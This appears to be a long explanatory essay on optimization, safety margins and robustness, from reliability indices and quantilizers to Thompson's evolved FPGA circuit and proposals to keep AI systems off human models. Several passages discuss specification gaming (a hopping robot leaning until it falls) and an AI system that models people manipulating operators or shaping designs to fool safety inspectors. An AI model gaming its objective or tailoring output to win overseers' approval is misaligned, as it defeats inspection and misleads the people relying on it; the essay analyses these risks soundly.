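Engineers often express the result as a reliability index, β. If the strength R and the load effect Q are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the index is:

β = (μ_R − μ_Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

The probability of failure is the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean. It is 2.3 percent at β = 2, 0.135 percent at β = 3 and 0.0032 percent at β = 4.

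Suppose the load on the rod averages 10 kN with a standard deviation of 1 kN, and the yield stress averages 250 N/mm² with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The strength of the 60 mm² rod then averages 15 kN with a standard deviation of 0.75 kN. The index is 5/√(0.75² + 1²) = 5/1.25 = 4, so the rod fails about once in 32,000 cases. The 40 mm² rod has an index of zero and fails half the time.

Unlike a fixed factor, a reliability target lets designers use less material when they have better information. If careful measurements reduce the standard deviation of the load to 0.2 kN, a rod of 50.6 mm² also reaches β = 4, with 16 percent less steel. But the extra steel also helped the rod resist buckling. At a length of 22 cm, the 60 mm² rod buckles at 11.7 kN, so it can carry the average load in compression. The 50.6 mm² rod has the same calculated reliability but buckles at 8.3 kN, which is below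 the average load.

The calculated probability also depends on the shape of the tails. Suppose the load has the same mean and the original standard deviation of 1 kN, but follows the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The 60 mm² rod still has an index of 4, because the index uses only means and standard deviations. The true probability of failure is about one in 540, nearly 60 times the figure calculated from the normal distribution. Bringing it back to one in 32,000 would take about 116 mm² of steel. As Hansson pointed out for material strength, test data rarely show which tail is right, so the calculated probability depends on which distribution is assumed.

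Very small calculated probabilities of failure are especially doubtful. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski calculate that with normal errors, a margin of 9.6 standard deviations reduces the chance of violation to less than 10⁻²⁰, but no engineer can be that sure of the model. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis of the 60 mm² rod has missed a failure mode that would break one rod in ten, this possibility alone adds one failure in 10,000. The added risk is about three times the calculated risk, and raising β for yielding may do nothing to reduce it.

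### Checking finalists with an unused evaluator

In independent checking, the search runs with one evaluator, and then a different evaluator that the search never used scores the finalists. This protects against choosing a design because the first evaluator overrated it, without making the search more cautious.

In the earlier search among 1,000 unsafe brackets, each bracket had a true stress of 287.5 N/mm² against a limit of 250. The simulation's errors had a standard deviation of 12.5, and at least one bracket passed 74 percent of the time. If a second evaluator is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it wrongly passes a given bracket only once in 740 cases. The chance that the search finds an unsafe bracket and the second evaluator accepts it is therefore about 0.1 percent. It is this low because the search selected for errors in the simulation, which doesn't make errors by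 the second evaluator any more likely.

This protection weakens with repeated use, and an engineer whose finalist fails the check will usually send another. The table shows what happens if many unsafe brackets that passed the simulation reach the same check.

| Unsafe brackets sent to the check | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one passes | 0.14% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |

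After 1,000 attempts, the check is no better than the original simulation, because it has become part of the search. This can happen with fewer attempts if the engineers learn why each bracket failed and adjust the next one to suit the check.

One response is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make the check stricter. For 100 attempts, lowering the check's limit from 250 to 235 N/mm² brings the overall chance of a wrong pass back to about one in 740, but it also rejects more sound brackets. The other is to keep a fresh evaluator for the final decision, which gets expensive if each one requires building and breaking a prototype.

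Two evaluators are seldom fully independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the check wrongly passes about one in 16 of the unsafe brackets that passed the simulation, compared with one in 740 if the errors were independent. If both evaluators use the same wrong load, their agreement is not evidence that the load is right.

A physical test can reveal failure modes nobody thought of. An engineer who has never heard of buckling will see it by pushing on the 40 mm² rod until it fails. But pulling on the rod would only confirm its predicted strength, so someone still has to choose a test in which the unforeseen failure can occur.

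### Staying near tested designs

Engineers can also limit the search itself, for example by adding the constraint that a design x lies within some distance r of a tested design x₀:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r

If the search stays close to known designs, the evaluator works mostly in conditions where someone has checked it. The drawback is that the search can't find a much better design further away. Measuring the distance also takes care, because checking each dimension separately is not enough, as with the part that had 1,000 dimensions.

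Small steps add up if each new design becomes the starting point for the next. The girders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were about 3.4 times as slender, relative to the span, as the trusses in Eldridge's plan. Thirteen successive increases of 10 percent would produce that change. A limit on step size is useful only if each step gets a test that could expose the danger. For a bridge, that means waiting for strong winds or putting a model in a wind tunnel.

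### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way to limit a search that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It starts from a trusted distribution, for example the designs that competent engineers would produce, weighted by how likely they are to produce each one. It ranks these designs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the designs they might produce.

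Let D(a) be the probability of design a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Within the top fraction, every design keeps its relative weight, and dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outside it, the probability is zero. (A design on the boundary gets something in between.) Therefore:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every a

Now let C(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the score leaves out, such as the harm from a hidden flaw. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding over all designs gives:

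expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

Nobody needs to know what the cost is or which designs have it.

Suppose one in 100,000 brackets in the trusted distribution has a hidden flaw that causes $50 million of damage. The expected cost is $500 per bracket. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most $50,000, because at most one in 1,000 selected brackets is flawed. This worst case occurs if every flawed bracket scores in the top 1 percent. If the flaw is unrelated to the score, the expected cost stays at $500. A maximizer, however, picks the highest-scoring bracket every time, so if that bracket is flawed, the cost is $50 million.

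The loss in score can be modest. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1 percent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.86. Taking the best of 100 designs drawn from the trusted distribution gives an average score nearly as high as the top 1 percent, at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected cost is also at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, because no design can be picked more often than it appears among the 100. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with a cost bound of this kind, which is consistent with its slightly higher score here (2.67 against 2.51).

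The bound depends on how rare flawed designs are in the distribution. If one bracket in 1,000 has the flaw, then with q = 0.01 the bound allows up to one in ten of the selected brackets to have it. The method also can't help if every high-scoring design is dangerous, because it picks only from those designs.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three bad choices in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the trusted distribution. The engineers would cause it once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each bad choice 100 times as likely, or one in ten, so it can cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. The risk can therefore grow by a factor of a million over three decisions, compared with 100 for a single decision.

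Quantilization's guarantee also depends on whether the hidden quantity is really a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the visible score plus an unknown part, and shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when that unknown part has an upper limit. If it can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, excellent designs may offset terrible ones in the trusted distribution's average, and the quantilizer may pick only the terrible ones. Simply imitating the trusted distribution then gives the best guarantee.

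Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score was deliberately wrong. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Trained with an ordinary learning algorithm, the robot learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations instead.

Quantilizers beat the ordinary algorithm on the true aim in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is too generous. Lack of data may partly explain the weaker results, since the top 1 percent amounts to about 38 demonstrations for hopping,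 nine for the car and four for pinball.

To use a quantilizer in practice, someone also has to build the trusted distribution and sample from it. A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem.

### Highly optimized tolerance

All these methods need a description of what the designer expects, whether a set, a probability distribution, a second evaluator or a stock of trusted designs. According to Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance, tuning a system to those expectations tends to make it fragile to anything else. Their forest model shows how this trade-off works.

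Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a simplified version exactly. One spark falls somewhere and burns the whole patch it lands in. Let p be the probability density of sparks at some place, s the area of the patch there, and c a constant that reflects how much land firebreaks take up. Smaller patches lose fewer trees to the fire but need more firebreaks. Per unit of land, the expected loss is:

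p·s + 2c/√s

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p = c/s^(3/2), so the best patch size is:

s = (c/p)^(2/3)

Patches should therefore be large where sparks are rare. If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one half of the forest than in the other, the patches in the half with fewer sparks should be 100 times larger.

Suppose the patches cover one hectare in the busy half and 100 hectares in the quiet half. The table compares this forest with two alternatives, first for the expected sparks and then with the two halves' spark rates swapped, perhaps because someone has built a road through the quiet half.

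| Patches in the busy half / quiet half | Length of firebreaks | Average area burned, expected sparks | Average area burned, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ha / 100 ha (optimal) | 1.0 | 1.1 ha | 99.9 ha |
| 3.3 ha / 3.3 ha (uniform) | 1.0 | 3.3 ha | 3.3 ha |
| 1 ha / 10 ha (capped) | 1.2 | 1.0 ha | 10 ha |

With the same length of firebreak, the optimal forest loses a third as much as the uniform one under expected conditions and 30 times as much when the sparks move. The optimizer protected one half of the forest by taking firebreaks away from the other. In the capped forest, 20 percent more firebreak removes most of that danger.

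Carlson and Doyle supported the theory mainly with statistics on the sizes of failures. In many systems these sizes follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Optimized forests also produce a power law. Later, *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) described a more general model, in which designers divide limited resources among possible losses, and compared it with data on web traffic and forest fires.

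A power law in failure sizes is weak evidence for this cause, because other processes produce one too. The best-known alternative is self-organized criticality, in which a system following simple rules reaches a state prone to avalanches without anyone optimizing it. The arrangement of the system is better evidence. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) explains that the two theories predict different landscapes. An optimized forest has firebreaks concentrated in particular places, while a self-organized one looks much the same everywhere.

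The forest model also fits real fires badly. According to Newman and colleagues, it predicts that fires at least 100 times as large should be 1,000 times as rare. In real data they are only about ten times as rare. In Carlson and Doyle's simulations they were roughly 100 times as rare. Newman and colleagues could not explain why this differed from their prediction, but suspected that the simulations had too few data points. The poor fit is stronger evidence against the simple forest model than against the general one. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* applies the theory to wildfires more loosely, counting both a manager's plan and an ecological compromise between growth and resilience as "optimization". This broader definition extends the theory to wild forests but makes it harder to refute.

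Newman and colleagues mainly criticize the objective of Carlson and Doyle's forester, who maximizes the average yield and so treats one fire of 100 hectares as no worse than 100 fires of one hectare. A risk-averse forester gives extra weight to large losses. In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, risk aversion made disastrous fires much rarer but lowered the average yield from 0.904 for the ordinary optimum to 0.900 when the aversion was fairly strong and 0.888 when it was stronger still. Newman and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that smaller patches would also protect against gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks. They also warn that risk aversion could reduce the yield more in other models.

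Having several designers may also help. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* divides the forest among self-interested owners who each plan their own part, and finds that the result can be robust without being very fragile to change. Such a forest is fitted less closely to where sparks are expected, so a change in where they fall harms it less.

The 2013 review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* gives living things as another example. An organism may cope with large changes in its surroundings and still die when a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that lets it cope. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a less well-adapted organism would have survived.

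*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) applies a related idea to economies, arguing from a physicist's point of view that optimization often drives complex systems to a critical point where they are most exposed to disruption. If each failing firm causes R₀ others to fail on average, and R₀ is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R₀) firms, which is two at R₀ = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Cutting spare stock and spare suppliers saves money in normal times but can push R₀ towards 1, where the last small savings add the most risk. The paper also finds that diversifying suppliers enough can remove the fragile state altogether, and concludes that the fragility is a design choice.

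The theory describes a tendency whose strength depends on the objective and on how the designer uses the resources saved. Some optimized designs perform well even outside their specification. The robust antenna did, but only against larger errors of the kind it was designed for.

### What too much margin costs

Adding margin often takes few resources at first but can take a great many as the margin grows. A 1,000 m steel cable holding 10 kN at its lower end must also carry its own weight, which adds 77 N/mm² to the stress at the top however thick the cable is. The steel yields at 250 N/mm².

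| Safety factor | Permitted stress | Area needed | Weight of the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 N/mm² | 58 mm² | 0.45 tonnes |
| 1.5 | 167 N/mm² | 112 mm² | 0.88 tonnes |
| 3 | 83 N/mm² | 1,580 mm² | 12.4 tonnes |
| 3.25 | 77 N/mm² | impossible | – |

A safety factor of 1.5 required 50 percent more steel for the short rod, but it requires 93 percent more for the cable. At a factor of 3, the cable weighs about twelve times as much as its load. Aircraft have a milder version of this problem, since a heavier wing needs more lift, more fuel and a stronger undercarriage. Aerospace engineers therefore accept factors of 1.4 or 1.5 and spend more on analysis, testing and inspection.

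Extra strength in one part can also make the whole structure less safe. Engineers designing building frames for earthquakes usually want the beams to yield before the columns, because a building can survive bent beams but may collapse if its columns fail. Beams much stronger than necessary can reverse that order. An optimization problem that sets only a minimum strength for each beam does not prevent this, so the engineer has to add a constraint that keeps each column stronger than the beams it supports.

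## Whether a purely technical objective can produce a hazardous design

The optimizers in the structural examples had no model of people. They worked with steel, air flow and loads, and several still returned designs that would fail in use. This matters for a proposal to make powerful AI systems safer by confining them to technical subjects.

### Keeping people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the case for avoiding "human models", meaning models of what people want, approve of or do. Their main concern is inspection. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people examine the plan before building it. If the system has learned what people approve of, a poor plan may still look good because it suits the inspectors. If the system knows only about transit, a plan that looks good is better evidence of a good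 plan. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a higher score becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect bugs to do less harm in systems without human models. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve abstract puzzles is less dangerous than one built to satisfy people's wishes, which would then work against them. And a system that knows little psychology would find it harder to manipulate its operators. They do not call these arguments decisive, but they ask for more research on systems without human models, alongside the usual kind.

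STEM AI, a related proposal from 2020, would train a powerful system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the system's internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. The proposal acknowledges that the best possible system of this kind might still develop aims that conflict with people's.

Both proposals mostly address dangers in which a system deceives people, manipulates them or works against them, and a buckling strut is not a danger of this kind.

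### The argument that a hazard remains

The argument has five premises:

1. The specification leaves out a condition or failure mode that matters.
2. A strong search finds a design with little reserve beyond the specification.
3. That design fails in the omitted condition.
4. The tests before use do not include that condition.
5. The failure seriously harms people.

If all five are true of the same design, it is hazardous, regardless of the knowledge or goals of the system that produced it. But all five have to be true. If, for illustration, each had an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about 3 percent. A risk of that size might be acceptable for a garden shelf but not for car brakes.

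Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and they write that this is one reason researchers turned to human models.

The premise about reserves is less certain. The theorem on unmentioned quantities shows that a search reduces them to their minimum when they compete with the score for resources, but some reserves don't compete with it and may remain.

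### Forbidding one extreme after another

In *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 wiki entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when a search produces a bad design, adding the missing constraint and searching again often fails to fix the problem. He proposes that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the possible solutions and looks to us like a "weird extreme". If the programmers forbid that solution, the next maximum is likely to be another extreme.

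In one example, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workplace. The programmer then forbids the agent from moving more than 50 kg of material, so it builds other machines that carry the water. Giving the agent full marks for any cauldron with at least four buckets of water doesn't help either, because it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by filling the cauldron again and again.

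Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis. His examples are thought experiments about an agent that acts in the world, whereas a design program only returns a drawing. He claims that simple patches fail, but not that the problem is unsolvable.

A steel strut gives a more ordinary version of the problem. The strut is 1 m long, has to carry 10 kN in compression, and is made of the same steel as the earlier rod. The optimizer can choose a solid rod or a round tube. The table follows it through two patches. (The loads are for perfectly straight struts, with separate checks for yielding and buckling.)

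| Limits in the specification | Lightest strut | Cross-section | Load it can carry | Load after 0.2 mm of rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Solid rod, 7 mm across | 40 mm² | 0.25 kN | 0.2 kN |
| Stress and buckling | Tube, 32 mm across, 0.4 mm wall | 40 mm² | 10 kN | 5 kN |
| Stress, buckling and a wall of at least 1 mm | Tube, 24 mm across, 1 mm wall | 74 mm² | 10 kN | 7.8 kN |

(With only a stress limit, tubes of 40 mm² score as well as the solid rod, so the first result is partly luck.)

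Adding a constraint against buckling produces a wide tube with a wall as thin as heavy foil, which rust or a dent can ruin. Requiring a thicker wall then produces a tube with no reserve against buckling. Each fix again leaves the design with little or no margin against some kind of failure, as Yudkowsky predicts.

But successive patches also make the strut safer. Light rust reduces the last tube's strength by 22 percent, compared with half for the tube before it, and a safety factor on the load would cover that smaller loss. Engineers also know most of the ways a steel strut can fail, so they may need only a few more constraints. Yudkowsky's claim is about advanced systems that search far more options than people can survey, and we can't infer from the strut how many patches such a system would need.

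He sees three main ways to avoid the problem: an objective that covers everything people care about, a system that limits how far it optimizes, and a system that avoids large effects on the world. Quantilizers are an attempt at limited optimization.

### A circuit that evolution designed

A well-known experiment in electronics shows that a search can use conditions nobody specified. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson (not the Thompson who studied shell buckling) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose many small cells can be reconfigured and reconnected by a computer.

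The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A string of 1,800 bits described how to configure a corner of the chip, 10 cells by 10. The algorithm kept 50 such strings, tested each one on the real chip, and bred the next generation mainly from those with the highest scores. Apart from small calibration constants, the score depended on:

|average output voltage at 1 kHz − average output voltage at 10 kHz|

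Designers normally use a clock signal, which gives every cell time to settle at 0 or 1 before the next step, so the exact speed of each cell matters little. Thompson provided no clock, and the cells respond in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the circuit appeared to work perfectly.

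To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values one at a time and kept each change if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells remained. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. One was especially important, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A normal circuit diagram shows neither effect, so an engineer who checked only the diagram would have removed these cells as useless.

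During evolution, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt bulb. The output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have stayed high, dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. He cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have stayed at zero, occasionally went high.

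*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes the circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature. The measured fault was milder, with occasional errors several degrees outside the temperature range it evolved in.

At its usual temperature, the circuit had a margin that was not part of the score. The algorithm tested it only near 1 and 10 kHz, but it gave a steady, correct answer for any frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz. Temperature shifts these thresholds, so a circuit without this margin would probably have lost points whenever the laboratory became warmer or cooler. If so, temperature variation during testing created the margin.

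The circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) repeated this kind of work on a modern chip in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent, so a circuit that relies on exact delays could easily fail on another chip of that model.

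Researchers evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a target frequency f. The score was 1/|f − n|, where n is the number of pulses in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 Hz. The score did not require regular pulses, which an engineer who wanted an oscillator would probably have taken for granted.

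These experiments support the premises about incomplete specifications and failure in conditions they omit. Thompson (1999) also concludes in *Explorations in design space* that evolution can reach circuits that designers using conventional methods never consider. But his circuit failed gradually and nobody depended on it, so the remaining premises need other evidence.

### Tests that miss the condition

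Some failures show no signs under nearby conditions. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen describe a logic gate that behaves as an AND gate at 27 °C and as an OR gate at 125 °C. An AND gate switches on only if both inputs are on, while an OR gate needs just one. At 27 °C the gate passes a test of all four input combinations as an AND gate, and repeating the test at that temperature would not reveal the change at 125 °C.

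The three engineers, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave the gate this behaviour on purpose. Tech Briefs, which publishes short engineering reports, describes a more typical case, in which an AND gate evolved for 27 °C gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. In that case, a test at a moderately high temperature could have revealed the problem before it became serious.

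Other conditions are hard to test because they are rare, develop over decades, or are too dangerous to create. A manufacturer can speed up corrosion in a salt bath, but only if it has thought of corrosion and knows how the bath compares with 20 years of weather.

### From a failed design to a hazard

Most failures are only a nuisance. Suppose an AND gate lets a factory press close only when the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. If heat makes the gate stay off, the press stops and the factory loses a shift. But if heat makes it act as an OR gate, one button is enough, and the press can close while the operator's other hand is inside.

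Both gates would have the same score at 27 °C, but one is hazardous because of the direction in which it fails and what the machine does next. An engineer can therefore reduce the hazard without predicting every cause of failure, by requiring that a fault leave the machine in a safe state. Lift brakes often work this way, with springs that close the brake if the power fails. The engineer has to include this requirement in the specification, because under normal conditions a lift without the springs works just as well and weighs less. Some machines, such as an aeroplane in flight, also have no safe state to enter after a fault.

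The number of copies in use also affects how hazardous a design is. If 1,000 trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, since a design with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 5 percent of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a single prototype, but a million copies, each used once under the trial conditions, could produce 3,000 failures.

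Identical copies also weaken redundancy. Suppose a drainage station has ten pumps and needs any six of them to keep a district dry. Each pump has a 1 percent chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, five or more pumps fail and the district floods in about one storm in 40 million. Now suppose the pumps share a design with clearances so fine that a certain kind of debris jams them, and one storm in 100 brings that debris. Each pump still fails in 1 percent of storms, but all ten fail together, so the district floods in one storm out of 100.

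Conventional products that share a design can also share its weaknesses. Strong optimization can make this danger worse if it removes the clearance that used to let debris pass through a pump. If competing manufacturers also use the same simulation or AI system, even pumps that look different could have the same weakness.

### Certification and staged use

The most practical reply is that engineers inspect and test an optimizer's design and regulators certify it before anyone installs it, and manufacturers often release it in stages.

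*Main engine of China's reusable rocket passes long-duration firing test* (Du, 2026) reports that CAS Space ran a new engine for 620 seconds in total, 3.5 times the rocket's expected flight time, under sustained heat and vibration. Testing the real engine this way gives a large margin on running time and can reveal faults nobody expected, but only for the conditions on the test stand. The margin is also smaller than it sounds for an engine meant for reusable rockets, since 620 seconds is the burn time of three and a half flights.

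Staged use helps because it exposes a design to real conditions that the test engineers didn't think of. How much it helps depends on whether those conditions occur in different places at different times. Suppose a new heating controller fails in a kind of cold spell that a town gets one winter in 50. The table gives the chance that a one-winter trial includes such a cold spell.

| Towns in the trial | 1 | 20 | 100 |
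|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spells strike towns independently | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| Each cold spell strikes every town | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If cold spells hit the whole country at once, adding towns to the trial doesn't help, and only running it for more winters would. Every controller also later fails on the same night in this case, so staged use is weakest against the failures that do the most harm.

Certification also relies on experience with earlier designs. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the requirements of accepted theory, and a standard written for thick-walled tubes may have no test for a wall of 0.4 mm. Still, a reviewer who notices that a design is unusual can ask for extra tests, which probably stop many hazardous designs.

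### Better models

Another reply is that specifications leave out less of the world as models improve. Engineers now check long bridges for flutter, so an optimizer with a modern wind model would reject a deck like the one at Tacoma Narrows.

People tend to use better models to make designs lighter, which can leave structures less safe than before, as the European wind-load calculations showed. A better model makes a design safer if the engineer keeps the old margin, or at least enough of it to cover what the new model still omits. A faster model also makes it easy to search many more designs, which may take the search beyond the range where anyone has checked the model.

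### Asking for robustness

The strongest reply is that robustness is also a technical objective. A system that can design a very light bracket can also, without any knowledge of people, design one that tolerates rust, stray loads and bad workmanship.

Thompson planned to test every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all these conditions. Because the chips could run at the same time, this would not slow evolution down. He later ran a smaller version with five chips at the limits of the permitted conditions, and a degree of robustness emerged in four out of five cases. Whitley and colleagues report that he named the apparatus the Evolvatron.

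Optimization sometimes produces robust designs even when robustness isn't specified as a goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes physical robots that evolved to drive towards a light. They often reached it by spinning, which worked better despite differences between the robots and got them stuck in corners less often.

*VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses AI agents to rewrite the program that lays out circuits on an FPGA. The agents improved the program for one circuit at a time, and the researchers then ran each version, unchanged, on other circuits. The rewritten versions beat the standard program in 17 of 19 such trials, so strong optimization for one case doesn't always produce something that works only in that case. But the score measured layout quality, and we can infer little about rare failures in a finished chip from a good average score.

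Published evidence on AI-designed hardware in everyday service is still scarce. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes a student competition to find out whether AI assistants can speed up the design, construction and testing of jet engines. These engines are physically tested, like other engines, but a student competition can't show how often a hidden fault would survive the tests and reach customers.

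Like every robust method, asking for robustness requires someone to list what the design must withstand. A circuit that evolved across ten chips and a range of temperatures has no guaranteed tolerance for radiation or for ten years of ageing. Protecting against more conditions also adds weight or cost, so a company that wants the lightest or cheapest product has a reason to keep the list short. Even so, because the hazard comes from what the specification omits, a purely technical objective can be reasonably safe if it includes varied conditions, safe states and a margin for conditions it doesn't list.

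### Loads that come from people

Human behaviour accounts for much of what an ordinary specification leaves out. Crowds walk in step across footbridges, operators tape down one of the two buttons on a press, and children climb furniture.

Suppose an optimizer minimizes the weight of a chest of drawers, subject to limits on strength and stiffness. The original chest weighs 50 kg, and its centre of gravity is 20 cm behind its front edge. A child weighing 23 kg climbs onto an open drawer, 35 cm in front of that edge. The child's tipping moment is 23 × 35 = 805 kg·cm, and the chest's resisting moment is 50 × 20 = 1,000 kg·cm, so it stays upright. (This leaves out the weight of the open drawer, which makes tipping somewhat easier.) The optimized chest weighs 30 kg and has a resisting moment of 600 kg·cm, so it falls on the child even though it meets every requirement in the specification.

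A purely technical objective can produce a hazardous design even if it doesn't refer to people and the optimizer has no bad intention. The remedy can also be technical, such as requiring a chest of drawers to stay upright with 23 kg on an open drawer. An optimizer can satisfy this constraint without knowing what a child is, but whoever writes the constraint has to know about children.

This complicates the proposal to avoid human models. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that nobody has a good way to turn vague tasks into correct specifications automatically without modelling people. A system with a model of how families live might account for the child and add the constraint itself. But it might also model what convinces a safety inspector, which would make the inspector's approval weaker evidence that the chest is safe.
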